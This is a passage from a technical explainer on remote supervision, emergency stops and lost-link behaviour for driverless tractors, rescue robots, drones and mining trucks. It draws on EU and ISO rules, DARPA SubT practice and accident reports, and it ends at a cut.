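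Neither kind of supervisor can lift the pipe out of the way, clear straw from a jammed tool or look underneath the machine. A farmer 15 kilometres away needs 18 minutes to drive there at 50 km/h, and noticing the alert and walking across the field could bring the total to half an hour. The staff in Richland would have to phone someone nearby. Anyone working beside the tractor needs a local emergency stop, such as a radio-operated button that meets IEC 62745.

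Even with a phone, a farmer would respond too slowly to protect a person in the tractor's path. Deere's current system can perceive objects up to 24 metres away, according to Vision Systems Design's *John Deere Unveils New Autonomous Machines*. A tractor travelling at 12 km/h covers that distance in about 7 seconds. If the farmer needed 20 seconds to notice the alert, open the video, understand it and press stop, the tractor would travel 67 metres in that time. If the tractor brakes by itself, it stops within about 4.5 metres, as in the geofence example.

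The tractor therefore has to make the first stop without help. The supervisor is more useful afterwards, when deciding whether the tractor can safely start again.

### The European Union's supervisory function

A new European law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), divides the work in a similar way. It defines autonomous mobile machinery as machinery that ensures all its essential safety functions in its working area without an operator's permanent interaction. The supervisor uses a "supervisory function", which the law describes as "remote non permanent surveillance" with the ability to give limited orders. Section 3.2.4 of the law's Annex III sets these rules for it:

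- The supervisor may use it only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state.
- These orders may work only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are operational.
- The machine must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of what it is doing, and an alert when something requires intervention.
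- If the function is not active, the machine must not be able to operate.

The first rule allows less than Deere's phone app does, since changing the speed or the tool's settings is not on the list. If read literally, the second would let a failed camera block a remote stop as well as a remote start. That would make the machine less safe, and it seems inconsistent with the law's requirement that the emergency stop work at all times. A sensible design would apply the camera condition to starting and moving, but accept a stop command even if the supervisor cannot see anything.

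The fourth rule doesn't specify what must happen when the link drops. A strict reading requires the machine to stop, because a supervisor who can't receive alerts has no active supervisory function. A looser reading lets the machine work through a short gap, because the law requires only "non permanent" surveillance. The law sets no time limit for the gap, although it requires machines that a person drives by remote control to stop automatically when no validation signal arrives within a specified time. A manufacturer could use a dead-man timer for the supervisory link too, and justify the timeout in the risk assessment. But a timeout long enough for a robot to work out of coverage all day would be hard to defend on either reading.

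Under Section 1.2.6, neither losing nor regaining a network connection may create a hazard. The machine must not start unexpectedly, nothing may prevent it from stopping once someone has given the command, and its protective devices must remain fully effective or trigger a stop.

The law requires safeguards that do not rely on the supervisor to keep people away from the machine. The machine must work in a zone enclosed by guards or protective devices, or detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles, or do both if the risk assessment requires it. Its control system must perform the safety functions by itself, even while carrying out a supervisor's order. For example, the machine should stay where it is if the supervisor presses start while a child is standing in front of it.

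However, these rules do not cover many of the best-known driverless farm machines. The law excludes tractors covered by the EU's separate tractor regulation, but applies to machinery mounted on them. A purpose-built weeding robot is therefore likely to need a supervisory function that meets section 3.2.4, while a conventional tractor with a self-driving kit may not. The tractor regulation has its own workplace safety requirements. A study of that regulation concluded that it was too early to set road requirements for autonomous tractors, according to CEMA's *Assessment of Regulation 167/2013 on agricultural vehicles (Mother Regulation) is released*.

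The EU machinery law applies from 20 January 2027. CEMA, the European farm machinery association, says that a correction moved the date from 14 January and that there is no transition period. In January 2026, industry groups asked for the cybersecurity provisions to be delayed. The EU amended the law that July, but EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) still gives 20 January as the start date. The amendment requires the European Commission to add requirements for high-risk AI by 2 August 2028.

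### ISO 18497 and California's operator rule

ISO 18497:2024 is the international standard for farm machinery, including tractors, that works partly or fully by itself. Its four parts cover design principles, obstacle protection, operating zones and testing. BSI's *Agricultural machinery and tractors. Safety of partially automated, semi-autonomous and autonomous machinery* describes the first part as a set of principles that should help others write more specific requirements. BSI notes that the part on operating zones does not cover the zone itself, so someone still has to choose the boundary and work out the geofence margin.

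A manufacturer could follow these principles and still have no agreed figure for how reliably its machine must detect a person. German workplace safety representatives consider the international documents unsatisfactory, according to KAN's *Driverless*. A working group of VDMA, the German engineering industry association, was still developing guidelines for testing how well machines detect people when *Agricultural Industry Initiatives on Autonomy* (2025) appeared.

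Since 1977, California's workplace safety code has required self-propelled farm equipment to have an operator at the controls while it moves under its own power. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that the operator may leave the driving seat but must stay within 10 feet (3 metres) of the controls, see the machine's path and be able to stop it. The machine may then travel at no more than 2 mph (3.2 km/h). At that speed, a tractor that normally tills at 12 km/h would lose almost three-quarters of its output.

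The state's safety standards board has rejected two petitions to change the rule, one from 2019 and another from the manufacturer Monarch Tractor in December 2021. Cal/OSHA, the agency that enforces the code, had found little empirical research on the safety of autonomous equipment. An advisory committee met three times, most recently in August 2025. As of 31 August 2026, the board had not given formal notice of a new rule, so the old one still applied.

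It is less clear whether the rule covers a field with no workers in it. Shipp's *California Farmers Push for Green Light on Autonomous Tractors* reported that Cal/OSHA had cleared driverless tractors for use when no workers are around. Angela Godwin, the agricultural commissioner of Mendocino County, reads the rule the same way, but The Mendocino Voice noted that Cal/OSHA had not confirmed her reading.

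The best argument for the rule is that nobody has shown how well these machines detect the people who work around them. But an operator on board can breathe in dust and pesticides or be hurt if the tractor rolls over, and KAN attributes at least half of all accidents on manually operated farm machinery to climbing on and off it. Tim Bucher, chief executive of the autonomy company Agtonomy, said in Western Livestock Journal's *Farm groups seek new autonomous tractor regulation* that his company operates freely in every other state.

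The two sides are deadlocked over evidence. Michael Miiller, who represented winegrape growers on the committee, said the unions wanted data from Californian farms, which existing law makes impossible to collect. Some of it could come from tractors that drive themselves with an operator on board, who would record every person the sensors missed. These records would help show how reliably the sensors detect people, but not how workers behave around a tractor with no operator on board.

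### Can anyone rely on the supervisor?

Marea de Koning and colleagues studied the new European law in *A comprehensive approach to safety for highly automated off-road machinery* (*Safety Science*, 2024). Tampere University's *Advancing the safety of AI-driven machinery requires closer collaboration with humans* (2024) argues that relying on human supervisors is impractical. Safety plans often expect them to step in when necessary, but people who watch automation get bored or confused, lose track of the situation and trust the machine too much. The machine therefore has to manage its own behaviour safely.

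The case for keeping a supervisor is that designers cannot foresee every hazard, and a person may recognise one the software misses. De Koning accepts this and concluded in her dissertation that human oversight remains necessary for now, even though people struggle to monitor complex machines for long periods, according to Tampere University's *Marea de Koning* (2025).

European law already partly meets the objection. Under it, designers should avoid monitoring that requires lengthy concentration, and the machine should alert the supervisor. But alerts work only for hazards the machine can recognise. If overnight rain has washed out the edge of a track and the sensors miss it, the farmer gets no alert and has no reason to look at the phone. With continuous monitoring, as at Carbon Robotics, someone might notice the washout, but boredom is again a problem.

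In *Safety and Highly Automated Machinery*, de Koning (2025) proposes five "levels of controllability" to decide how much a design may rely on the supervisor. The levels depend on how well the machine recognises a hazard and how well it can respond, compared with how fast a person could react. If a child is 20 metres ahead, the tractor has to recognise the hazard and respond by itself. If straw is slowly building up near a hot exhaust, an alert to the farmer's phone may be enough. De Koning says the method's effectiveness still needs study.

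KAN, the German commission in which employers, workers, government and accident insurers agree positions on safety standards, puts technical measures before organisational ones in *Safety of highly automated, driverless mobile agricultural machinery* (2025). Onboard protection therefore comes first, and the supervisor can only add to it. To see why this order makes sense, suppose a detector misses one person in 1,000 and the supervisor notices half of those in time, which is generous given the delays above. Together they miss one person in 2,000. A detector that missed one in 100,000 would reduce the risk far more, even with nobody watching.

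But KAN also says that current assistance systems do not detect people reliably enough to serve as the required protection. It wants tests with dummies of adults and children in everyday clothes, standing, kneeling and lying down. The tractor's safety system should also monitor whatever the tractor is pulling, and prevent the tractor from moving off if the combination is unsafe.

More sophisticated onboard software may not close the gap soon. In *Technical design requirements of a safety reasoning module for run-time risk reduction* (2025), De Koning, Minav and Ghabcheloo examined a tree-harvester module that would assess risks as they arise and choose a response. They report that existing hardware and software limit what the module could achieve, and that the desired risk reduction may not be feasible for that machine.

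KAN is still right to put onboard protection first, but that ranking does not ensure the protection is adequate. If the detector is unproven, adding a supervisor on a phone does little to compensate. Keeping people out of the field, or driving slowly enough to stop within the distance at which detection is reliable, would do more.

### When satellites fail

Satellite positioning alone is usually accurate to within metres, but planting in rows needs accuracy to within centimetres. Tractors get this accuracy from correction signals sent by another satellite or by a base station on the ground. In April 2023 an Inmarsat communications satellite failed, cutting off corrections to many tractors in Australia and New Zealand, and farmers lost automatic steering during the sowing season. Most of these tractors had drivers who could steer by hand, but a driverless tractor that needed the same signal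 would have had to stop.

The solar storm of May 2024 was harder to deal with because some tractors still had a position, but it was wrong. The storm, the strongest in about two decades, came while farmers in the American Midwest were planting maize, and it disturbed the layer of the atmosphere that satellite signals pass through. Some farmers stopped work. Landmark Implement, a Deere dealer, warned customers that rows planted during the storm might not match the positions their guidance systems would later use. A tractor returning to weed between those rows could drive over the crop.

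A supervisor watching on a phone is unlikely to notice that a row is 30 centimetres out of place, so the tractor has to check its position against other sensors and stop planting when the likely error exceeds what the job allows. Its position estimate may still be accurate enough to keep it inside its geofence, so it could drive slowly to the edge of the field and wait.

The supervisor's link can also fail. Starlink went down worldwide for about two and a half hours on 24 July 2025. A tractor that tills 12 hectares an hour and has to stop without the link would lose 30 hectares of work in that time. Restarting could add to the delay. If 100 stopped tractors each need two minutes of attention from one member of a team of five, the last one would restart 40 minutes after the link returns. A farm that receives both positioning corrections and the supervisor's commands through one satellite service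 can lose both at once, so separate services are better.

### What stopping costs at planting time

Farmers buy these machines partly to finish before the weather changes. Christopher Murray, a marketing manager at Deere, said in Farmers Hot Line's *John Deere Unveils 2026 Technologies with Sprayer, Planter, Combine Automation* that autonomy helps farmers hit their "ideal operating window". Carbon Robotics promotes its constant monitoring as a way to reduce stoppages, according to Precision Farming Dealer's *Carbon Robotics Introduces Tractor Autonomy Solution with Real-Time Remote Supervision and Control*.

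Suppose a farmer has 600 hectares to prepare for planting and rain is due in 60 hours. The tractor covers 12 hectares an hour, so the job takes 50 hours of work. After every hour of work, the tractor stops for something that turns out to be harmless, such as dust or a tall weed.

| Time to clear each stop | Land ready before the rain |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes, by phone | 600 hectares, with about 8 hours to spare |
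| 10 minutes | 600 hectares, with less than 2 hours to spare |
| 20 minutes | 540 hectares |
| 30 minutes, by driving out | 480 hectares |

If rain delays planting on the last 120 hectares by a week, and the delay costs 5% of a crop worth €2,000 a hectare, the farmer loses €12,000. Restarting the machine by phone after every stop avoids that loss, but after 40 harmless alerts the farmer may press "resume" without studying the picture.

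The farmer may then be tempted to prevent the stops by making the detector less sensitive so that it ignores dust, lengthening the link timeout, or moving the geofence closer to the road. As with the mine technician's longer timeout, no one would notice the danger until someone was kneeling in the dust in the machine's path.

The European law requires the manufacturer to set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. It prohibits both the operator and the machine from changing settings in a way that could create a hazard. In practice, the manufacturer can lock the detector's sensitivity but let the farmer change the route and reduce the speed.

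Slowing down where dust often causes stops can also save time. At 6 km/h the tractor raises less dust than at 12, and it has longer to identify an object before it must brake. If half of the stops, 25 in all, happen on the dustiest 5% of the land, halving the speed there adds 2.5 hours to the job. Preventing all 25, at 20 minutes each, would save more than 8 hours. The tractor can also send the manufacturer a recording of every needless stop, so that engineers can improve the detector and test it again before farmers have a reason to turn down its sensitivity.

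## Keeping control of robots in disaster zones

A robot that stops in a collapsed building may be somewhere nobody can safely reach, whereas someone can usually drive out to a driverless tractor that stops in a field. The collapse may have destroyed the local network and made the floor plan useless, so the robot has to map the site as it moves. Its operators cannot know in advance where they will lose contact. They also can't clear the area of people, because the robot is there to find them and rescuers may be crawling through the same gaps.

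Stopping can also do harm. A 50-kilogram robot that halts in the only passage blocks the rescuers behind it, and if its battery runs out there, someone has to drag it clear. Operators therefore try to keep the communications link for as long as they can, and they decide before the robot goes in what it will do if the link fails.

### Cables, relays and other robots

| Method | What it offers | How it fails |
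|---|---|---|
| Cable | A fast link through concrete and steel | Snags, breaks or runs out |
| Relay radios dropped along the route | A longer radio link with nothing to drag | One dead relay can cut off everything beyond it |
| Another robot as relay or messenger | Can reach a robot that is unable to move | Slow, and takes a robot away from the search |
| Return to the last place with a link | Needs no extra equipment | No contact on the way, and the route may have closed |

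A line of relays fails if any one of them fails. If each of six relays has a 98% chance of working, the whole chain has only an 89% chance. A mesh network is more reliable because messages can take another route around a dead relay, but a single tunnel may offer no other route.

Teams often combine these methods. *Development of Communication Technology for Search and Rescue Robots* describes how Hada and Takizawa controlled rescue robots 700 metres away over a network that mixed cable and radio. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022) describes a cabled rover that served as a communications hub for walking and flying robots. In earlier rounds of that competition, the team's walking robots also carried relays to drop, according to *CERBERUS* (2022).

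### How Fukushima lost Quince

Quince, a tracked Japanese rescue robot, began work at the damaged Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in June 2011. Radio is unreliable behind a reactor building's thick walls, so operators controlled Quince over a communications cable. On 20 October, during its sixth mission, it reached the top floor of the unit 2 building but got stuck on the third floor on its way back.

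Nuclear Engineering International reported that the cable had snagged, while *Japan's Robots* says it snapped. Both may be true. Asahi Shimbun's *Disaster relief robot Quince stuck in Fukushima reactor* reported that the robot got stuck first and lost communication later, which could happen if the cable jammed and then broke.

Fetching the robot would have been dangerous. Nuclear Engineering International reported that it had measured 40 millisieverts an hour on the third floor that day. In half an hour, a worker there would receive 20 millisieverts, the average yearly limit that international guidance recommends for radiation workers. The cable also remained a problem. Almost eight months later, TEPCO, the plant's operator, marked it on the map of a planned route for a second Quince (*Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station Unit 2 Reactor Building Inspection (June 13)*, 2012).

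Software that retraced the route might have saved Quince if its cable had broken. But a robot attached to a snagged cable can't drive back unless it can release the cable first. According to the motor supplier maxon, the later Quinces wind their cable automatically, and operators can steer them by radio if the cable breaks.

Operators may also have to consider where a robot will do the least harm if they lose it. In 2017 a crawler belt jammed on another Fukushima robot, about three metres short of its target area. TEPCO disconnected the cable and left the robot there, according to World Nuclear News' *Robot surveys Fukushima Daiichi containment vessel*. Newser's *Robot Enters Fukushima Reactor, Doesn't Fare So Well* reported that it would not block a future probe there. A team searching a collapsed building could mark wide spots on the way in, so that a robot with a failing battery or motor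 can pull aside while it can still move.

A second robot can also help. IEEE Spectrum's *Fukushima Robot Operator Writes Tell-All Blog* reports that one lesson from the operator's blog was that emergency robots work best in pairs or teams.

### How NeBula's robots drop relays and regain contact

The Subterranean Challenge was a competition run by DARPA, the American military research agency, which held its final in September 2021. Teams sent robots into tunnels, urban structures and caves to find objects such as backpacks, phones and mannequins that stood in for survivors. Each team had one supervisor. Team CoSTAR, led by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, ran its robots on software called NeBula. Agha, Otsu and colleagues (2025), in *An Addendum to NeBula*, explain how the robots extend their own network:

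1. A robot monitors the signal and the shape of its surroundings. When the signal becomes too weak, it prepares to drop a relay.
2. It checks whether another robot's relay would cover much the same area. If so, it keeps its own.
3. It releases the relay. The small motor that held the relay then tries to close again, and if something is in the way, the relay has jammed.
4. If the relay has jammed, the robot drops another.

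The team's wheeled Husky robots carried six relays each and its four-legged Spots carried two. An elastic band helped push the relays out because gravity alone had not been enough. AFCEA reported that another team's robots carried up to ten relays and dropped them when a human operator prompted them. This lets a person choose where the relays go, but the person has to choose before the link fails.

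NeBula's robots also share a map of checkpoints, each with a signal-to-noise ratio. A route is only as good as its weakest hop, so three hops with ratios of 30, 25 and 12 decibels count as 12. The checkpoint takes the value of the best available route to the base. The ratio limits how much data the link can carry:

C = B log₂(1 + SNR)

C is the capacity in bits per second, B is the bandwidth in hertz, and SNR is the signal power divided by the noise power. At 20 decibels, the signal is 100 times as strong as the noise, and each hertz of bandwidth can carry up to 6.7 bits per second. At 0 decibels, the signal and noise are equally strong, and the limit is 1 bit per second per hertz.

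When a robot has too much unsent data, it stops exploring and heads for the nearest area with a ratio above 20 decibels. It waits there until less than 200 kilobytes remain unsent. If the backlog has not shrunk after 60 seconds, the network may be congested, so the robot moves to a strong checkpoint closer to the base.

In a limestone mine, a Husky robot also had a time limit. After more than 10 minutes out of range, it retraced its path until it regained contact. A robot moving at half a metre per second could travel 300 metres beyond the network in that time and need another 10 minutes to return, so its supervisor might wait 20 minutes to give it an order.

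The backlog rule works well for retrieving data but is less suited to sending the robot orders. If a robot clears its backlog before it reaches the checkpoint, it resumes exploring at once, perhaps before the supervisor notices it is in range. For firmer control, a designer could give the robot a lease for each trip and make it wait at the checkpoint for a renewal.

### Emergency stops in the Subterranean Challenge

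DARPA's *SubT Challenge Finals Rules* required three kinds of emergency stop:

| Stop | Who could use it | Robots that needed it | Time to become motionless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team's radio stop | The team's supervisor or safety officers | All | 30 seconds for one robot, 60 for all in range |
| Recovery radio stop | DARPA staff on the course | Over 0.5 kg | 30 seconds |
| Button on the robot | Anyone beside it | Over 10 kg | 5 seconds |

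DARPA's *Qualification Guide* (2021) required teams to film all three working on each type of robot before the event. Thirty seconds gives a drone time to land or a walking robot time to settle, but it is a long time for someone standing nearby. A tracked robot moving at 1.5 metres per second could cover 45 metres in that time. After sending the command, recovery staff would therefore need to wait for the robot to stand still before approaching it.

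The recovery stop halted a robot only when the robot received a stop signal, because a robot that stopped whenever it lost radio contact could not have explored beyond radio range. DARPA's *Transponder and Emergency Stop Integration Guide* (2019) describes a handheld transmitter that broadcasts the signal 5 to 30 times a second. Receivers on the robots could relay the signal to other receivers, which helped it get around corners.

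Once triggered, the receiver kept signalling a stop until someone reset it or it restarted. After a restart, it signalled normal operation again, so a brief power failure could cancel the stop if the transmitter was no longer in range. The industrial standard for radio stops, IEC 62745, does not allow this. But DARPA forbade teams to reset the receiver during a run without permission, and the button on the larger robots let the crew stop them without radio.

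### How the robots fared out of contact

DARPA did not expect to end a run merely because a team had lost contact with its robots, according to its *Questions and Answers* (2021). Robots that could carry on alone had an advantage. Australia's CSIRO Data61 team found that depending on an unreliable mesh network had held it back in the first round. *Heterogeneous Ground and Air Platforms, Homogeneous Sensing* (2021) reports that the team's most successful robots later worked beyond communication range for long periods.

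Working alone also had drawbacks. In one of CoSTAR's runs in the final, a Spot lost contact after 600 seconds and fell 80 seconds later, with 22 messages about what it had found still unsent. A second Spot came close enough to collect the data and delivered 10 of the messages to the base. A messenger robot can therefore recover some of a lost robot's data, but it would usually deliver a stop command too late. At 1 metre per second, it needs more than three minutes to cover 200 metres.

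The supervisor's equipment can fail too. During one run by the Czech-Canadian team CTU-CRAS-NORLAB, the operator lost half of the base station's display and contact with most of the robots in a brief power cut. The robots and their relays kept running on batteries, according to *System for multi-robotic exploration of underground environments CTU-CRAS-NORLAB* (2021). This helped the team's score, but the operator could not have stopped most of the robots. In another run, one of the team's robots turned too close to an obstacle and snapped off all its relays, because its software did not account for them sticking out at the back. The robot stayed within range, so the network was not affected.

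These results support letting a robot explore alone where nobody can get in its way. DARPA kept its staff out of the robots' sight, and the survivors were mannequins. In a real collapse, the robot may meet a rescuer while it is out of contact, so it also needs sensors that detect people and must move slowly enough to stop in time.

### The Athena rescue robot's radio stop

A stop for people working close to a robot can be cheap. In *Athena*, Fabian, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) describe a 50-kilogram tracked robot whose handheld radio stop costs less than €90 in materials. The transmitter uses three radio links at once. Bluetooth Low Energy and ESP-NOW, a short-range link between small controllers, each carry about 20 messages a second, and LoRa, a slower long-range radio, carries about nine.

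If none of the three delivers a message for 300 milliseconds, the robot cuts the power to its motors. At its top speed of 1.5 metres per second, it travels 0.45 metres in that time. The transmitter also has a softer stop that leaves the power on, which may be better when the arm is holding a load or the robot is on a staircase.

The team switched the stop on and off 1,000 times in each of five situations:

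| Situation | Average delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| Clear view, 12 metres | 8 ms | 29 ms |
| Behind a pillar, 3 metres | 8 ms | 113 ms |
| Through a glass door, 12 metres | 8 ms | 62 ms |
| Through a building wall, 12 metres | 33 ms | 128 ms |
| Clear view, 12 metres, LoRa only | 249 ms | 268 ms |

Fabian and colleagues reported no failures in 5,000 trials, though this does not rule out a rare one. They timed how long the power took to return after someone released the stop, because the voltage in their measuring circuit fades slowly after a cut. A release command should take as long to arrive as a stop command, so the figures are a fair estimate of the radio delay. The trials did not measure how quickly the robot comes to rest or test the 300-millisecond timer. The team could test the timer by switching off the transmitter while the robot is driving.

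The stop's range is about 20 metres with obstacles and over 70 metres in the open. LoRa may reach further than the other two links, but its messages are about 110 milliseconds apart, so losing two in a row would trigger the timer. In rubble, the robot would soon stop for lack of a signal. The team built the device for experiments, where an operator stands nearby. A rescue team could use a timer this short while people are near the robot and switch to a longer one before it goes in alone.

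### When a drone loses its link

Many outdoor drones respond to a lost link in four steps:

1. The drone hovers for a few seconds in case the link comes back.
2. It climbs to a preset height that should clear nearby buildings and trees.
3. It flies straight to its home point, usually the place where it took off.
4. It descends and lands.

Suppose a drone loses its link when it is 800 metres away at a height of 40 metres, and its return height is 100 metres. It hovers for 10 seconds, climbs for 20 seconds at 3 metres per second, flies back for 80 seconds at 10 metres per second, and descends for 50 seconds at 2 metres per second. Nobody can redirect it during these 160 seconds. A rescue helicopter flying at 50 metres per second covers 8 kilometres in that time, so it could have been well out of sight when the link dropped.

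The climb is particularly dangerous because it takes the drone towards the heights where helicopters fly. DJI has replaced its geofences with warnings on the pilot's screen, which cannot change the drone's course while the link is down. The drone team should agree on a return height and route with whoever coordinates the aircraft, and change them before a helicopter arrives. If no height is safe, the drone could land at a cleared spot nearby.

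A wrong home point can send a working drone to the wrong place. The drone may have taken off before it had a good satellite fix, or from a boat that has since moved. The rescue team may have moved its base after an aftershock, and the old landing place may now be full of people. Before take-off, the pilot should check the home point on the map, and the software should reject one beyond the drone's battery range. If the base moves, the pilot has to update the home point while the link still works.

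Indoors, a climbing drone would hit the ceiling, and there are no satellite signals to guide it home. CoSTAR therefore planned for its drones to lose contact as a normal part of the mission. The operator gave each drone its task while it was still in sight, and the drone was to return to the staging area before its battery ran out, after at most about 20 minutes. This works only if the drone can find its way back, and in the run described above, the team's only drone got stuck after 60 metres.

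Drones sometimes fail to follow their lost-link sequence. On 4 July 2019 the remote pilot of a 95-kilogram Airspeeder, a demonstrator for a flying racing car, lost control of it at Goodwood in southern England. The pilot's team operated the kill switch, but it had no effect. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch found that the aircraft climbed to about 8,000 feet (2,400 metres), entering airspace where flights to Gatwick Airport wait to land. When the battery ran out, it fell into a field about 40 metres from occupied houses. Nobody was hurt. A radio-operated kill switch needs a backup on the aircraft, such as a separate unit that cuts the motors above a set height.

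The rules in force in 2025 and 2026 set goals for when a drone loses its link, rather than a fixed sequence of actions. European Union product rules for drones in classes C1 to C3, which cover many of the small drones on sale, require a reliable and predictable way to recover the link or end the flight with less risk to others. In the United States, the Part 107 rules for small drones require the pilot to ensure that the drone would pose no undue hazard if control is lost for any reason. The pilot must also give way to all other aircraft. Since nobody can steer a drone out of the way without a link, the pilot has to plan a safe return before take-off.

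### Orders that arrive too late

When a robot comes back into range, it may receive several minutes' worth of orders at once. Agha and colleagues found that ROS 2, a widely used set of robot software, could resend a fixed number of stored messages after a reconnection but could not select which ones to resend. They built their own system for queuing data. Queuing orders requires even more care, because an order that was sensible when sent may be dangerous when it arrives.

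Suppose that at 10:00 a supervisor orders a robot to go through a doorway and search the next room, but the robot is out of range. At 10:06 two rescuers crawl into that room from the other side. At 10:10 the robot regains contact and receives the order. If it obeys, it may drive into the rescuers.

An expiry time keeps a robot from acting on an outdated order. The supervisor's station marks each order with the time it was sent and how long it remains valid, and the robot discards the order once that period ends. The robot's clock has to be roughly right, but a few seconds of drift matter little for an order that is valid for minutes. If the robot has restarted and its clock may be wrong, it should discard any waiting orders to move and request new ones.

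The robot also needs an order of priority. An emergency stop comes first, then the robot's own limits, then the supervisor's latest override, and finally the stored mission. Sequence numbers show which override is the latest.

Releasing a stop needs an extra safeguard. Suppose the supervisor stops the robot, releases it, and then stops it again because a rescuer has appeared. If the release is delayed and arrives after the second stop, a robot that obeys the latest command it received will drive off. Each release should therefore identify the stop it cancels, so that an old release cannot cancel a new stop.

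Finally, the robot has to check that the order still fits the situation. "Reverse five metres" is safe only from the position the supervisor had in mind. If the robot has since turned a corner, the order could send it down a stairwell. The station can attach that position to the order, and the robot can reject the order if it has moved too far away. It should then report why, so that the supervisor doesn't assume it is carrying out the order.

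| Order | Example of how long it is valid | Check on arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Joystick movement | 0.3 seconds | No stop is in force |
| Reverse five metres | 10 seconds | The robot is within half a metre of the assumed position |
| Search the next room | 5 minutes | The route is open, and no newer order or sign of people conflicts with it |
| Release stop number 41 | 30 seconds | Number 41 is the latest stop, and the area is clear |
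| Emergency stop | Until someone releases it | None |

An emergency stop command should remain valid until it reaches the robot. If it arrives ten minutes late, it usually just leaves the robot idle, though in a narrow passage the supervisor may have to move the robot out of the rescuers' way. A drone in the air should normally respond to the command by landing rather than cutting its motors.

An order's expiry time also has to allow for delivery delays. If a messenger robot takes four minutes to deliver an order that is valid for two, the order will expire before it arrives. The supervisor could make it valid for ten minutes, but then the receiving robot has to rely more on its own check of the room. If that robot cannot tell whether people are inside, it should wait beside the doorway, without blocking it, until it gets a new order.

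## Testing whether the stop will work

A truck may run for months before anyone presses its emergency stop. If a relay sticks or a software update disables the dead-man timer, nothing looks wrong until someone needs the stop. Operators therefore have to test the stop by deliberately halting the machine in the places where they use it, and repeat the test for as long as the machine is in service.

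Published standards supply only part of the procedure for testing a stop. ISO's *Agricultural machinery and tractors* (2024), the part of ISO 18497 on testing (ISO 18497-4), has annexes on environmental influences, test objects and example test procedures. A table in the European edition matches the standard's clauses to the legal requirements for machinery. The table shows that the standard covers starting and power supply failure, but marks stopping and control circuit failure as "not covered". A tractor manufacturer therefore needs other evidence that the stop works. One source is ISO 13849-2, a general standard for validating safety-related control systems, which ISO 18497-4 refers to.

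The Western Australian mining code from the Department of Mines and Petroleum recommends a separate area for commissioning and written tests based on the system builder's procedures. The tests should cover the safety systems, the machine's performance and how the parts work together. Each result should be traceable to the version of the system tested, so that nobody relies on a pass from an older version.

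### A test plan for a haul truck

At 50 km/h, the truck with a 2-second timeout should overrun by about 90 metres on level ground and 136 metres on a 10% downhill ramp. To test this, the mine closes a stretch of road, keeps everyone out and starts at low speed.

Before the first stop test, the team drives every route the truck will use and logs the signal through the truck's own antenna. The log should include delays, lost messages and the time the truck takes to switch between wireless cells. The team repeats the drive during a normal shift, because an excavator parked in front of the mast can create a gap in coverage that doesn't appear when the pit is empty. It then runs some of the stop tests where reception is worst.

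The team breaks the link in several ways, because each one checks a different part of the stop:

| What the team does | What this checks |
|---|---|
| Presses stop while the link works | The active stop, from the button to the brakes |
| Switches off the wireless access point | The dead-man timer |
| Weakens the signal gradually | The response when only some messages arrive |
| Freezes the supervisor's display but leaves the radio on | Whether heartbeats continue when nobody can see the truck |
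| Resends old messages | Whether the truck rejects them |
| Cuts power to the truck's receiver | Whether the stop output opens |
| Cuts the link to several trucks at once | Whether they keep far enough apart |

A truck with a failed timer still passes the stop-button test every time, so a mine that runs only that test could miss the fault for years.

For the timer tests, the team measures the overrun and how long the stop takes. It uses its own equipment, since a fault in the truck's computer could also corrupt the truck's log. It tests the truck fully loaded on the steepest ramp and judges it by the longest stop. If the truck stops within 130 metres on nine downhill runs but takes 150 on the tenth, it fails because that run exceeded the limit, even though the average of 132 is well within it.

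The team should also measure how far the truck drifts sideways. *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, 2022) reported that driverless trucks at one mine stopped immediately when they lost the network, and that these stops often carried them out of their lanes.

A stop that works on a dry test road may fail on a wet one. *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2024) describes an empty driverless truck that lost traction at 47 km/h on a curved downhill ramp. It slowed to 9 km/h, left its path, braked hard and slid into the bank of earth beside the road. Initial findings were that someone had put too much water on the ramp and that the truck had "operated as designed". The mine should test the truck on a wet ramp, increasing the speed in small steps, to find the highest speed at which it can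 still stop in its lane.

### Testing the restart

When the link comes back, the truck should stay where it is until it receives a new command. The team should test this with a dummy obstacle behind the truck as well as in front. In the 2019 collision at Christmas Creek, according to a news report that Burgess-Limerick and colleagues quote, the reversing truck stopped when it lost communications. After the Wi-Fi returned, the truck's laser scanner detected a parked truck behind it and it stayed still, but then it reversed into the parked truck.

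Manual recovery of a stopped machine also needs testing. In 2018 a driverless truck stopped on a ramp in Western Australia, and the mine created a single lane so that other trucks could pass. A worker boarded the stopped truck and drove it up the ramp into the path of a passing one. The system that broadcast the truck's position had not finished starting up, and nothing in the cab showed this. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues point out that every component had functioned as intended, so testing the components individually would not have revealed the problem.

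The Western Australian code calls for testing after repairs, scheduled maintenance and upgrades, and when a machine returns to autonomous service. The NSW Resources Regulator's *Autonomous Mobile Mining Plant* (2020) adds routine checks of the most important safeguards as part of the mine's maintenance programme. Software updates take the most work, and Burgess-Limerick and colleagues report that mines put considerable effort into testing them, partly because manufacturers give little information about what has changed. Unless the manufacturer can show that an update does not affect the stop, the mine has to assume that it might and repeat the full set of tests.

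A test can disable a machine, as NASA found when it lost contact with the STEREO Behind spacecraft during one. The first full test should take place where people can recover the machine if it doesn't restart. An AUV, for example, could be tested in a shallow harbour with a line attached to the vehicle.

### Drilling the people

A working stop button is no help if the supervisor doesn't notice a problem. In 2019, at a mine in New South Wales, a trainee under instruction was supervising three semi-autonomous dozers from a remote station when an excavator strayed into the strip where one was working. The trainee was looking into a fault on another dozer, and the dozer near the excavator appeared only in small pictures at the side of the screen. It reversed into the excavator and kept pushing towards its programmed position, hitting the excavator several times. About 14 seconds after the first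 contact, the dozer lost traction and its control system shut it down. The excavator's operator was unhurt.

A useful drill would begin with a problem on a machine the supervisor isn't watching, and measure how long someone takes to press stop. If the supervisor knows when the drill will happen, the measured time will be too short. The mine should run some drills at night and some with the usual radio channel out of use.

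The Western Australian code recommends both tabletop exercises and drills that involve everyone on site, with a debriefing as soon as practicable. A drill should continue after the stop until the crew has found the right truck, read its mode light and locked it out.

### What a clean test record proves

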